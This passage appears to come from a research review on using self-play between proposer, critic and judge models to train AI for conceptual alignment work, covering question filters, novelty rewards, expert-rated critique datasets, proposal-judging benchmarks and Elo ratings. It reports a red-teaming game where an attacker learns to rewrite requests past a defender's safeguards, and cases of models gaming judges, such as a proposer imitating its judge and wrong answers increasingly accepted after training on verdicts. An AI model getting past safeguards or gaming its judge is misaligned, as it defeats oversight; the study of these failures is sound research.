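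Screening the questions can matter more than perfecting the reward. In *Survive or Collapse*, where the solver predicts the output of the task-setter's programs, a filter admits a program only if it runs and prints the same output twice. With the filter, accuracy rose from 14 per cent to between 67 and 71 per cent under all three reward combinations tested, including one where the solver earned reward only for agreeing with itself. Without it, all four combinations tested ended below 1 per cent. Solvers rewarded for agreement learned to give the same wrong answer every time. Solvers rewarded for matching the true output also failed, because the training pool filled with programs whose output was ambiguous.

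Even with the filter, the solver learned quickly for only about 160 steps, improved more slowly by practising on stored programs until about step 440, and then stalled. By then, fewer than 1 per cent of the task-setter's programs were entering the pool. Relaxing the filter did not help, and admitting 40 per cent of the failed programs reduced accuracy on the main task to 0.4 per cent.

This is partly encouraging for conceptual work, because the filter checks the question and does not need the solver's answer to be right. Experts could screen alignment questions in a similar way. But requiring every question to always give the same result would exclude most conceptual questions, so the experts would instead have to judge whether each question was clear enough to argue about.

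### An opponent that keeps learning

Self-play can also widen a model's range. Liu and colleagues designed a game in which an attacker either rewrites a request to get past a defender model's safeguards or makes a harmless request look dangerous so that the defender wrongly refuses it. A separate classifier decides who won. The researchers compared an attacker trained against a fixed defender with one trained against a defender that was also learning.

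Against a fixed defender, the attacker used a single tactic in 86.3 per cent of its attacks, even when it started from very different requests. When the defender was learning, no tactic exceeded 30 per cent. By one measure, the attacker effectively used 4.6 tactics with self-play and 1.9 without, and its self-play attacks were 17.8 per cent more varied in meaning. Once a defender learns to resist a tactic, the attacker has to find another. By the same logic, a critic should have more trouble relying on one stock objection if the proposer is learning to answer it.

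Two features of the experiment limit the comparison. The attacker always started from one of 26,000 requests in an existing dataset, so it never had to invent subjects. The defender could also counter a tactic by responding safely, and the classifier could usually recognise a safe response. A proposer has no comparable reply to the objection that "a sufficiently capable model would find a way round this", unless the judge learns to discount it.

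### Different weights, different families and older opponents

Giving each role its own weights does little by itself to prevent mode collapse. Dineen and colleagues used separate models as task-setter and solver, and the task-setter's output still narrowed within two rounds. The two models had started as copies, but pairing an 8-billion-parameter task-setter with a 4-billion-parameter solver produced almost the same average score as pairing models of equal size.

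Mixing model families helps somewhat against shared blind spots. When Zhou trained the Qwen model against a Llama judge, the pass rate overstated accuracy by 0.40, compared with more than 0.70 when the model judged itself. Some of that improvement may be because the Llama judge was stricter. When Zhou trained the model to satisfy judges from three families at once, the share of its wrong answers that all three accepted still rose from 41 to 73 per cent. A larger judge outside the panel also accepted more of the wrong answers, 85 per cent instead of 56.

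Zhou's explanation is that all the judges respond to the same signs of plausibility, so an answer that looks more plausible gets past each of them more easily, however the panel combines its votes. This evidence is about judges, and none of these experiments tested a critic from another model family, which might have knowledge the proposer lacks and would have to name the flaw instead of just voting.

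Developers of game-playing systems often train a model against its past versions so that it doesn't forget how to beat old strategies. This helped in the Self-Play Critic experiment on mathematics, because an older critic made the games more even. The evidence on whether it increases variety is less encouraging. *PopGen* (2026) examined cooperative games, including one in which players have to meet at one of four landmarks. The researchers ran self-play five times, training four separate players in each run. Only one run produced players that between them favoured all four landmarks, and in another run all four players chose the same one. Adding earlier versions of the players did not help, because they followed the same conventions with less skill. A critic and proposer would not have these players' reason to settle on a convention, but past versions still cannot supply an objection that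 no version of the model ever raised.

### Novelty and outside problems

Rewarding novelty reduces plain copying. *CompassPlay* (2026) rewards a task-setter for problems that would push the solver's weights in the same direction as some reference material. In one experiment the reference was the solver's proof of a theorem that the task-setter could see, and the task-setter learned to return the same theorem, often with only the names changed. After 75 iterations, 96 per cent of its usable problems were near-copies. Multiplying the reward by a measure of how few words the new problem shared with the original reduced that figure to below 0.5 per cent.

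Novelty alone was not enough to make the problems useful. With novelty as the only reward, the solver proved about 8 fewer theorems on average than with a reward for difficulty, while with both parts of the CompassPlay reward it proved about 14 more. These differences are small compared with the roughly 2,000 theorems proved, and the researchers ran each version only once.

How designers measure novelty also matters. Dineen and colleagues studied a task-setter that already lost reward for near-duplicate wording, and its output still narrowed. They had more success by blocking a random quarter of the model's vocabulary in each batch, which kept it from relying on fixed phrases. This raised the larger solver's average by 4.4 points but lowered the smaller solver's by 1.8. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) reports that, with rewards for varied structure and duplicates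 removed, 300 of its self-generated problems were more varied than 300 from an existing dataset. That comparison counts words and pairs of words, so it could miss the kind of narrowing Dineen and colleagues found.

A word count would be a poor measure of novelty in alignment plans, because a proposer could earn the novelty reward by restating an old plan in new vocabulary. A critic could do the same with an old objection. Even the Alignment Research Center found it hard to tell whether a counterexample was new or an old one in a different form.

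Bringing in problems from outside has the best record, although every test of it also used a reliable checker. A second CompassPlay experiment used as its reference a fixed set of 32 mathematics problems that the task-setter never saw. Average accuracy was 1.5 points higher on coding tests and 2.7 points higher on mathematics than with a reward for difficulty, over three runs each. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) started from 274 program specifications derived from human-written problems. A model wrote more specifications at a chosen level of difficulty, and a proof checker accepted a program only if it met its specification on every permitted input. On two sets of new problems, the solver succeeded on 25 and 16 per cent of first attempts, compared with 11 per cent on both when it trained only on the original specifications. Wilf and colleagues found that the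 checker and the control of difficulty were both essential.

Alignment researchers could supply questions in the same way, and could add new ones whenever the players' arguments became repetitive. The questions would probably need to come from people with different backgrounds, since entrants to the ELK contest converged on similar ideas even without training that pushed them together. A proposer could still answer every new question with the same vague plan if the judge kept accepting it.

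## Whether model judges agree with experts about conceptual arguments

Vague plans would stop winning if the judge could distinguish specific objections from stock ones and real flaws from invented ones. Researchers tested judges on mathematics and code against answer keys, but conceptual questions have no answer key, so researchers can only compare a model's ratings with those of experts.

### 1,461 rated critiques

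Cooper and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, built the Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA) dataset for this comparison. The 2026 version contains 560 texts that each argue for a position, and 1,461 critiques of them. The subjects include decision theory, ethics, philosophy of mind, politics and AI safety. Emery Cooper rated nearly all the critiques, and other researchers independently rated some of them, for a total of 2,140 ratings.

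In the smaller 2025 version, models wrote about half of the critiques. The researchers had models write many critiques and had the best model judges rate them. They then picked by hand from those on which the judges disagreed and those the judges rated highly, rightly or wrongly. Many of the critiques are therefore hard for models to judge. The human raters could not see who had written a critique, though a model's style was often obvious. They took 5 to 15 minutes to rate a short critique.

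They rated each critique from 0 to 1 on seven dimensions, including centrality (how much the position depends on the claims under attack) and strength (how far the critique refutes those claims). The product of these two ratings measures how far the critique refutes the whole position. A product of 0.25 means that a reader who had fully accepted the position should become 25 per cent less confident in it. A critique that thoroughly refutes a side issue has high strength but low centrality, so its product is low.

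The rating rules would discourage some stock objections that a critic might learn. For example, a critique that says only that a position fails to justify its claims should generally get a strength of 0. But a critic rewarded on the product alone could still list every objection it could think of, because adding bad arguments to a good one lowers a critique's correctness but usually not the product.

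### A false objection that a model rated highly

One text in the dataset tries to derive an "ought" from an "is", which many philosophers think no purely factual argument can do. Its two premises look factual. The first is that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and the second is that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. The text then draws the moral conclusion that Bertie ought to marry Madeline.

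One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". This is a mistake, because the premise only reports a belief. Even someone who thinks there are no moral obligations could accept it. The real flaw, identified in another critique, is in the second premise. It implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do, which is a moral claim.

Three experts rated both critiques. The table also gives the ratings that Claude Opus 4, a model from 2025, gave the mistaken one.

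| Dimension | What it measures | Mistaken critique, experts | Mistaken critique, Opus 4 | Sound critique, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centrality | How much the position depends on the claims under attack | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Strength | How far the critique refutes those claims | 0 to 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Correctness | How much of the critique is true | 0 to 0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| Clarity | Whether a careful reader can pin down its meaning | 1 | 1 | 0.9 to 1 |
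| Dead weight | How much of it contributes nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Single issue | Whether it keeps to one point | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Overall | How good it is, all things considered | 0 to 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.95 to 1 |

Opus 4 noted that the first premise was "grammatically descriptive" but held that the content of the belief introduced a moral claim. Cooper and colleagues call this a fairly typical failure, in which a model reaches a wrong conclusion without much thinking. Models that were first shown examples of rated critiques could reason more thoroughly and avoided some of these mistakes.

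In a proposer-critic game, the judge could score a proposal as 1 minus the product of centrality and strength. With Opus 4's ratings, Aunt Dahlia's argument would score 0.1. That score is roughly right because the argument does fail, but the critic would earn a high reward for a false objection. If the argument were sound, the same kind of objection would also make the verdict wrong.

### From ratings to a score

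Cooper and colleagues compare a judge with the experts using the weighted pairwise ranking error. It covers every pair of critiques of the same position that the experts rated differently. If the judge ranks the pair as the experts did, the loss is zero. If it reverses them, the loss is the difference between the experts' two ratings, and if it rates them equally, the loss is half that difference. To get the error, they average the loss over the pairs for each position, then average the results over all positions.

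If experts rate three critiques 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4, a judge that reverses only the last two loses 0.1 on one of the three pairs, so its error is about 0.03. A judge that puts the best critique last loses 0.4 on one pair and 0.5 on another, for an error of 0.3. Weighting each reversal by the difference between the experts' ratings makes sense because a small difference may be only noise. On the 2025 version, random ratings had an error of 0.173, and the best model, GPT-5, had 0.080.

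The measure doesn't depend on how high the ratings are. A judge that rated the mistaken critique of Aunt Dahlia's argument 0.9 and the sound critique 0.95 would make no error on that pair. This may be good enough for a training signal, but not for an evaluation score.

Researchers report newer results as a correlation. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, a model's LMCA score is the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average overall ratings, multiplied by 100. A score of 0 means random guessing. Cooper and colleagues estimate from the agreement between experts that even a perfect judge would score only about 85, because expert ratings are noisy.

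LMCA makes up 60 per cent of the Conceptual Reasoning Index, and two other tests make up 20 per cent each. One tests whether a model's stated beliefs and preferences are consistent, for instance whether it rates "A and B" as more probable than A alone. The other has 407 multiple-choice questions about decision theory, many about agents that face accurate predictions of their behaviour or interact with copies of themselves. A perfect model could score about 100 on each of these two tests, so the ceiling for the whole index is about 91.

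On August 10, 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest score on the index, 73.6 ± 2.1. Claude Fable 5 scored lower, although it did better than Opus 5 on many other benchmarks. The two smaller tests can contribute at most 20 points each, so Opus 5 must have scored at least about 56 on LMCA. The best LMCA scores were still well below 85. Cooper and colleagues loosely estimate that models will start to reach the ceiling around August 2027.

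### How far the experts agree

To test the ratings, four to six researchers independently rated about 50 of the critiques and then discussed them for seven or eight hours. They were instructed to change a rating only because of a point about the argument, not because others disagreed. Most large disagreements shrank to 0.3 or less. Researchers with opposite views about one critique's conclusion largely agreed on how strong the critique was.

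Cooper and colleagues found that the largest disagreements came mostly from different readings of the text. In some cases it was unclear whether the position had already allowed for an objection. In one example, the position was that the state should make every residential district match the country's ethnic mix, relocating households if necessary. The critique was that people have a right to choose where they live. The overall ratings ranged from 0.13 to 0.70, partly because the raters disagreed about whether the position had already taken this objection into account.

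Another disagreement came from differing intuitions. According to one text, poverty doesn't make people less free, because only interference by others can do that. The critique compares a person born without legs with a person whose government removes their legs at birth, and argues that it is odd to call only the second one unfree to walk. The raters differed in how compelling they found this comparison, and their overall ratings ranged from 0.35 to 0.78. An alignment plan will often depend on such intuitions, for example about whether good behavior in tests is enough reason to trust a model.

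Experts still agreed with each other more than models agreed with them. Caspar Oesterheld and Emery Cooper both rated 209 critiques. Oesterheld's ratings differed from Cooper's by a weighted average of 0.139 across the dimensions, while GPT-5's differed from Cooper's by 0.208. But four of the six raters wrote the paper, and they concede that other raters might have produced different results.

### Training a judge on expert ratings

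*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* trains its judge from Qwen 3.6-27B, an open model that was much worse than Claude Opus 4.8 at rating these critiques. The judge is asked for a single digit from 0 to 9, with no reasoning beforehand. Its rating is the average of the digits, weighted by the probability it assigns to each. If it gives 7 a probability of 60 per cent and 8 a probability of 40 per cent, the rating is 7.4. This method uses much less compute than sampling several long answers, and it gives the same rating every time.

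It also makes training simpler, because experts only have to rate each critique. Training a judge's written reasoning would require them to write out good reasoning for every critique. The developers train the model so that its probabilities form a bell curve around the expert's rating. If they trained only the average, the model could match a middling rating by splitting its probability between 0 and 9.

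The developers split the data into training and test sets in five ways. The trained judge did better than the original model on all five test sets, and on average it closed about half of the gap to Opus 4.8, which had the advantage of reasoning before it answered. Longer training helped more. In one of the five splits, three passes through the training data reduced the ranking error from 0.111 to 0.076, and twelve passes reduced it to 0.053, even though the longer run used only 262 rated critiques.

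Most of the improvement came from recognising poor critiques (those the expert rated 0.1 or lower). The table gives the results for one of the test sets.

| Poor critiques written by | Number | Average rating before training | Rated 0.9 or higher before training | Rated 0.9 or higher after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 58 | 0.72 | 29% | 0% |
| People | 42 | 0.62 | 10% | 0% |

The original model may have overrated writing because it was fluent and confident. When building the dataset, Cooper and colleagues also deliberately included critiques that model judges had overrated, which could explain some of the difference between models and people.

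A judge could improve on this test by learning that critiques in a model's style are usually bad. That shortcut would be useless in self-play, where a model writes every critique. The developers checked for this shortcut by having the critiques rewritten, and the trained judge kept its advantage. Results were mixed on Mandarin translations, where the trained judge did worse than the original model in two of the five cases, possibly because the developers had stopped the training too early. The rewritten critiques rule out the possibility that the judge merely memorised wording, but the judge could still rely on a cue that survives rewording, such as the kind of objection models tend to raise.

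### What a critic would learn from such a judge

Suppose a critic training against the original Qwen judge writes ten poor critiques of the same plan. If each independently has a 29 per cent chance of being rated 0.9 or higher, the chance that at least one gets such a rating is about 97 per cent. Training would then reinforce whatever made that critique look good. At the 10 per cent rate for human critiques, the chance would be about 65 per cent.

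The ranking error would barely reflect this. If the experts rate two critiques 0 and 0.05, reversing them adds only 0.05 to the loss for that pair. But if the judge gives the worse one 0.9 and the other 0.1, training strongly rewards the critic for the worse critique. Early in training, when most of a critic's objections may be poor, such mistakes could greatly affect what it learns.

The trained judge gave none of the 58 poor model-written critiques a high rating. A sample of that size could easily miss a weakness that affects up to 5 per cent of poor critiques, and a critic makes many thousands of attempts in a training run. The 58 also included no critiques from a critic trained against this judge. The judge in Zhou's self-play experiment accepted many more wrong answers once a model had trained on its verdicts.

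Developers could collect the critic's most successful critiques, ask experts to rate them, and train the judge again on those ratings. Rating 100 short critiques would take one expert 8 to 25 hours. That seems feasible, given how much the judge learned from 262 critiques, but the experts would have to keep catching the critic's mistakes as they become harder to spot.

### Judging research proposals

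Models do much worse at judging a whole research plan. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested whether models could pick the better of two proposals for empirical AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions, such as how to anticipate attacks on a safety system that nobody has designed tests for. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored the proposals from 1 to 5. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

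Before the discussions, researchers agreed about which of two proposals was better only 53 per cent of the time, little more than chance. Discussion alone did not improve agreement, which was 49 per cent afterwards. But when a researcher reported strong confidence after a discussion, researchers from the other pair agreed 68 per cent of the time. Baig and colleagues therefore kept only comparisons in which a confident researcher had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. This left 92 pairs of proposals, for which they estimate human agreement at 77 per cent.

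The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60 per cent of the pairs. Almost all the others scored within the range expected from guessing, including Opus 5, which leads the Conceptual Reasoning Index. With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points, so the test provides little evidence about which model is better.

In the comments on *TASTE*, a reader objected that neither the people nor the models had enough time and resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and the models wrote fairly little and could not search the web. More thinking did help Fable 5, which scored 48 per cent at its lowest effort setting and 60 per cent at its highest. Of the five models tested at different effort settings, only Fable 5 improved with effort both when comparing two proposals and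 when scoring them one at a time.

### Why proposals are harder to judge than critiques

The two benchmarks use different measures, but this doesn't explain the gap. If ratings followed bell curves, a judge with a correlation of 0.56, the lowest that Opus 5 can have on LMCA, would correctly pick the better of two random critiques about 69 per cent of the time. This figure is a rough estimate because LMCA ratings don't follow bell curves closely, but it is well above the near-chance results on proposals.

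Some of the gap comes from specific weaknesses in the models. Reversing the order of two proposals changed a model's stated preference by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the original question, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question. On the 74 pairs in which they answered different questions, Fable 5 scored 69 per cent.

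The way the researchers produced the proposals may also have made the test harder. Opus 4.6 repeatedly wrote several proposals and kept those it rated best, so it had already discarded the ones a model could recognise as weak. The remaining proposals were more likely to differ in ways that models don't notice. The same would happen in self-play, because a proposer trained on a judge's verdicts stops writing plans that the judge can tell are bad.

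But the main reason is probably that a proposal is harder to judge than a critique. A judge of a critique has the position and the objection in front of it and has to decide whether the objection defeats the position, while a judge of a proposal has to predict whether a technique will work, know what others have tried, and weigh importance against difficulty. Baig and colleagues recorded the researchers' discussions to find out why they disagreed. Different expectations about how techniques or future models would behave accounted for 23 per cent of the disagreements, and different ways of weighing importance, feasibility and novelty accounted for 21 per cent. Another 17 per cent arose because someone had misread the proposal.

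Models do better when they can see how their experiments turn out. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models eight open-ended research problems, and a separate coding agent ran the experiments they designed. The models could change their approach after each result. The best model, Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much computing power as the best human experts to reach the same performance. The models were doing research instead of judging other people's, so feedback is not the only difference between the tests. Still, the result suggests that the models' trouble with proposals is not a general inability to think about research.

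This is a reason to ask the judge in the proposer-critic game about one objection at a time, rather than whether a plan is good. Models are better at that task, and the critic would have to raise issues such as feasibility and earlier work. But a plan can survive every objection and still not be worth pursuing. To choose between two sound plans, the judge would again have to do what models did badly on the *TASTE* benchmark.

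### When experts agree and are wrong

All these tests treat expert opinion as the right answer. How far that is justified depends on whether anything besides opinion can correct the experts. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls alignment research conceptual when neither experiments nor formal proofs help much in evaluating it, regardless of how much conceptual thinking it required. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but it isn't conceptual research in this sense, because scientists could evaluate it by its predictions and its mathematics.

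Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about how well people can evaluate empirical alignment research. He compares it to biology and physics, where human evaluation has a decent record and companies have commercial reasons to improve it. He is more worried about conceptual alignment research, which he compares to philosophy and forecasting the distant future, where the record is worse. By his definition, choosing between two research proposals is partly conceptual even when the research is empirical, because nobody has run the experiments yet.

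In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, written at the UK's AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that alignment includes many tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed, so people tend to make the same mistakes. Adding more experts would not correct these mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, widely believed in the luminiferous ether, a medium that supposedly carried light waves. If a group of them had rated arguments about light in 1880, they would probably have agreed closely and marked down a critique that denied the ether existed.

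Physicists gave up the idea of the ether after an experiment by Albert Michelson and Edward Morley in 1887 and Einstein's special theory of relativity in 1905. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment lacks a safe way to correct mistaken ideas like this. If researchers wrongly conclude that a powerful model is safe, they may discover their mistake only after a company has deployed the model.

They also expect expert approval to mean less when a model has been trained to get it. Training on human ratings removes errors that people notice, so a larger share of the remaining errors are ones people miss. Models may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For instance, an AI agent that builds a test for deceptive behaviour might give the file a name that reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. A panel of experts could therefore judge a trained proposer's arguments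 less reliably than arguments written by people, even if its members agreed with each other just as closely in both cases.

### Rating one argument at a time

In LMCA, experts rate single arguments instead of conclusions, which reduces but doesn't remove the effect of a shared mistake about the conclusion. Physicists in 1880 who believed in the ether could still have recognised that a particular argument for it was circular. The agreement between raters with opposite conclusions supports the idea that people can judge arguments this way, since their ratings can't simply have followed from their beliefs.

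Raters cannot always judge arguments separately from conclusions, however. Some texts in the dataset rest openly on a disputed view, and if a critique simply rejects that view, raters have to take a side. One text argues that selecting an embryo because it will become a deaf child is morally similar to deafening a newborn baby. The critique replies that selection harms nobody, because the child would otherwise not have existed. Many people find this reply convincing at first, but philosophers have raised serious problems for the theory behind it. Cooper and colleagues could not always agree on how much of that wider debate a rater should take into account.

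Bowkis and colleagues accept that dividing a hard question into smaller ones helps if people can judge the smaller ones more easily, but they consider it an open question how far this holds in alignment. They worry most about how to combine the answers. Suppose ten studies each have a 30 per cent chance of missing a model's hidden aims. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss them is about six in a million. But if all ten rely on the same theory of model behaviour, which has a one in ten chance of being wrong, and all would fail if it were, the chance is at least one in ten. Experts could therefore judge each study accurately and still be far too confident that the model has no hidden aims.

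A critic could object that the ten studies depend on the same theory, and an expert or a well-trained judge might recognise this objection as strong. LMCA tests only the second of these steps, whether a judge recognises a good objection once somebody has raised it. Researchers can also use the dataset to score objections that models write.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing training and oversight methods on research projects that finished after a model's training data ends, so that people know the outcome but the model does not. Researchers could test experts similarly by asking them to rate the arguments for and against a prediction before the results are in, then checking whether the arguments they rated highly favoured the right answer. The test would work only for questions that events eventually settle, and answers about the safety of far more capable models might come too late.

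## Turning wins and losses into a measure of research skill

A self-play run produces thousands of wins and losses as a by-product, so they are a more convenient source of evidence about a model's research skill than expert ratings, which take hours. However, the raw win rate compares each player only with its current opponent. It can stay at 50 per cent while both players improve, or while both get worse, for example if the proposer's plans become vaguer and the critic's objections become staler.

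### Elo ratings

Chess players solved part of this problem with the Elo system, which gives every player a number. The difference between two players' numbers predicts how often one will beat the other. If A has rating *R*<sub>A</sub> and B has rating *R*<sub>B</sub>, the share of games A should win is:

*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*<sub>B</sub> − *R*<sub>A</sub>)/400))

On the Elo scale, a model is expected to win 50 per cent of rounds against an opponent with an equal rating, 64 per cent with a lead of 100 points, and 76 per cent with a lead of 200. In an invented example, three models play the proposer-critic game in pairs, swapping roles halfway through each set of 100 rounds.

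| Pairing | Rounds won by the first model | Rating gap this implies |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 64 of 100 | 100 |
| B against C | 64 of 100 | 100 |
| A against C | 76 of 100 | 200 |

Ratings of 200 for A, 100 for B and 0 for C fit all three results, but with 100 rounds the true gap between A and B could easily be anywhere from about 30 to 175 points.

Only the differences between ratings are meaningful, because adding 1,000 to every rating would change no prediction. The chess table in *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (2026) sets the weakest of 39 AI models at zero, which puts Gemini 4 Carbon at 1,648 and Gemini 3.8 Flash at 1,459. The formula predicts from this 189-point gap that Gemini 4 Carbon would take about 75 per cent of the points in games between them, but the ratings don't show how far either model is from perfect chess. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) could measure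 the distance from perfect play on small boards by setting zero at a program that never makes a mistake. The same method isn't available for alignment research, because there is no perfect researcher to set at zero.

### What the ratings hide

Now suppose C beats A in 64 rounds of 100, and the other two results stay the same. This could happen if A is good at exposing missing steps in B's plans, B is good at exposing C's false premises, and C writes plans too vague for A to attack. Each model has won 100 of its 200 rounds, so all three get the same rating. Elo therefore predicts an even contest in every pairing, even though one model in each pairing wins 64% of the rounds.

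*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) gives an exact test of whether Elo can reproduce a set of win rates. The test converts each win rate into the rating gap it implies, then adds up the gaps around each loop, such as from A to B to C and back to A. Elo can reproduce the win rates only if every loop adds up to zero. The gaps in the table above add up to 100 + 100 − 200 = 0, but those in the cycle add up to 300. The paper also proposes giving each player extra numbers to represent the cyclic part, which improves the predictions but no longer puts the players in a single order of skill.

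A cycle also makes the ratings depend on who takes part. If a near-copy of C joins the three models and every pair plays equally often, B rises about 49 points above A because it now has a second opponent that it beats, although A still beats B 64 times in 100. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) warns that such clones can be used to manipulate Elo. *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024) proves that the ratings still converge when players form cycles, but to values that depend on how often each pair meets. This matters for self-play because developers save many versions of the same model during training, and neighbouring versions are near-copies.

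Ratings can be unstable even when a program checks the answers. *When Elo Lies* (2026) found that the same model's Elo in programming contests varied drastically with the choice of contests, the order of submissions and chance.

A single rating for both roles also doesn't show which role a model is good at. Model A's rating of 200, for example, could come from excellent criticism and mediocre plans. Developers could avoid this by rating each model separately as a proposer and as a critic.

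The formula also doesn't check the judge's verdicts. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) has each debater defend both sides of a question, averages the win rates, and treats the result as a measure of persuasiveness. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) rates persuasion and truth separately. A debating strategy earns its persuasion rating by beating other strategies. For the truth rating, two strategies form a team and play against the question, which has its own difficulty rating. The truth rating requires an answer key, so it isn't available for conceptual questions.

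### Games between checkpoints

A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved partway through training. Researchers can play checkpoints from different stages against each other to see changes that the ordinary win rate doesn't show. Kenton and colleagues did this for their mathematics debates, pairing each proposer and critic with opponents from the same point in training and from points 5 per cent of the run earlier and later.

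They arranged the results in a grid with a column for each proposer and a row for each critic. The invented grid below has the same layout, and each cell gives the proposer's win rate.

| | Proposer at 20% of training | Proposer at 25% | Proposer at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic at 20% of training | 50% | 55% | 60% |
| Critic at 25% | 45% | 50% | 55% |
| Critic at 30% | 40% | 45% | 50% |

Along any row, the critic stays the same and later proposers win more often, so the proposer is learning. Down any column, the proposer stays the same and wins less often against later critics, so the critic is learning too. The diagonal shows the games played during training, and the proposer's win rate there is always 50 per cent. It would also be 50 per cent if both players were getting worse, but then the proposer's win rate would fall along each row and rise down each column.

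In the Google DeepMind grid, the proposer's win rate rose along the rows until about 40 per cent of the way through training and decreased down the columns until about 25 per cent. Beyond those points neither pattern was consistent, so both players had probably stopped improving. The proposer's accuracy on held-back problems levelled off at about the same time as its win rates. Kenton and colleagues saw no clear cycles, although games between versions so close together could miss a slow cycle, in which a late player loses to a much earlier one.

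The grid cannot show that either player is right, because the same judge decides every game. A proposer that learned to impersonate the judge, as the one trained without a critic did, would show the same rising win rate against a fixed opponent as one that learned mathematics. Kenton and colleagues could tell which had happened because they also had the answer key. Alignment plans have no answer key, so developers could use the grid to see when learning had stopped but not what the players had learned.

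### Google's AI co-scientist

Google applied Elo to research ideas in its AI co-scientist, which it introduced in 2025. The system is a group of language-model agents that propose hypotheses, criticise them, rank them and revise the best. To rank them, an agent simulates scientific debates over which of two hypotheses is better and picks a winner each time. The Elo ratings are given to the hypotheses, not the models, so a high rating is supposed to indicate a good idea.

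Google's researchers compared the ratings with correct answers on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Higher-rated answers were correct more often. This is useful evidence that the debates measure more than style, but it comes from questions with settled answers.

Agreement with GPQA can also be less informative than it looks. *The Metanym Game* (2026) scores models without an answer key, and its scores for 12 models closely follow their GPQA results. According to the paper's own audit, both numbers measure broad capability, so their agreement doesn't show that the game's factual score tracks truth. This concern applies less to the co-scientist, because that comparison was between answers from one system. It would apply fully to validating a self-play rating by showing that highly rated models also do well on science tests.

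Laboratory work gives a better test. Gary Peltz, a Stanford researcher, was looking for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis (scarring of the liver) and picked two candidates from his own reading. According to Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), neither showed any benefit in tests on live human liver cells, while two of the three drugs proposed by the co-scientist did. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* adds that experts had selected the three hypotheses from the top of the ranking, and that the two successful drugs were not toxic to the cells. In *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*, one of them, the approved cancer drug vorinostat, reduced one kind of disease-related change in the cells' chromatin (the packaging of their DNA) by 91 per cent.

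With only five drugs, both successes would land among the co-scientist's three picks 30 per cent of the time even if success had nothing to do with who chose the drug. The co-scientist's picks were also compared with Peltz's, not with hypotheses that the tournament had ranked low, so the comparison can't show how much the ranking contributed.

A second case does concern the ranking. José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London had spent years working out how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. They gave the co-scientist the question before publishing the answer. *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* reports that the top-ranked of the system's five hypotheses matched their finding that the DNA takes tails from various viruses. A random ordering would have put that hypothesis first one time in five. The system also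 had a head start, because the team had given it their 2023 paper on how these pieces of DNA take virus tails. Penadés has said that everything needed for the answer was already in print and that the system put it together.

Later studies have tested model rankings more systematically. In *Before the Action* (2026), models compete by writing hypotheses, and a model judge compares the hypotheses in pairs. Experts judged 1,500 of the same comparisons. The judge's and the experts' rankings of the models had a Kendall correlation of 0.90, so they put about 95 per cent of pairs of models in the same order. In biomedicine, the co-scientist's main field, the correlation was only 0.53, or about 76 per cent of pairs, although the judge and the experts agreed on the top places.

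That work also compares arena results with a machine-learning conference's acceptance decisions, which depend on neither the judge nor those experts. Hypotheses taken from papers submitted to the conference did better in the arena when it had accepted the paper. Acceptance is another expert opinion, so this is further evidence that arena results match expert opinion, not that the winning hypotheses are true.

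A model may also favour ideas because they appeared in its training data. *Do LLMs Know a Good Hypothesis When They See One?* (2026) ranked published hypotheses by the probability a language model assigned to their wording. This worked at least as well as asking a much larger model to rank them. The hypotheses were already in print, so the model's familiarity with the text could explain part of the result. The researchers plan to repeat the test with unpublished hypotheses ranked by experts. A judge with this bias would score alignment ideas lower for being new.

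### Counting planted flaws

Another approach scores the critic against a fixed standard instead of in a tournament. Researchers plant known flaws in pieces of work and count how often the critic finds them.

OpenAI used this method for CriticGPT, a model it had trained to criticise code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), CriticGPT and an ordinary version of ChatGPT each caught many more inserted bugs than human reviewers did. The reviewers were contractors who spent a median of 50 minutes on a task and sometimes lacked the knowledge it required, so their results do not show the best that people can do. CriticGPT's score is hard to interpret because OpenAI had trained it on inserted bugs. The result for ordinary ChatGPT is more informative, since it had no such training.

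The contractors also made fewer comments than the models. A critic that comments on everything will eventually find the planted bug, so a score has to weigh hits against false alarms. Suppose two critics each read 50 plans with a planted flaw and 50 intact plans that experts have accepted.

| | Planted flaws found | Intact plans called fatally flawed | Difference between the rates |
|---|---|---|---|
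| Critic 1 | 40 of 50 | 30 of 50 | 20 points |
| Critic 2 | 30 of 50 | 2 of 50 | 56 points |

Critic 1 finds more flaws but is much less useful, because its judgment that a plan is flawed is only weak evidence of a real flaw. The 2025 Self-Play Critic project used untouched steps for the same purpose as the intact plans here.

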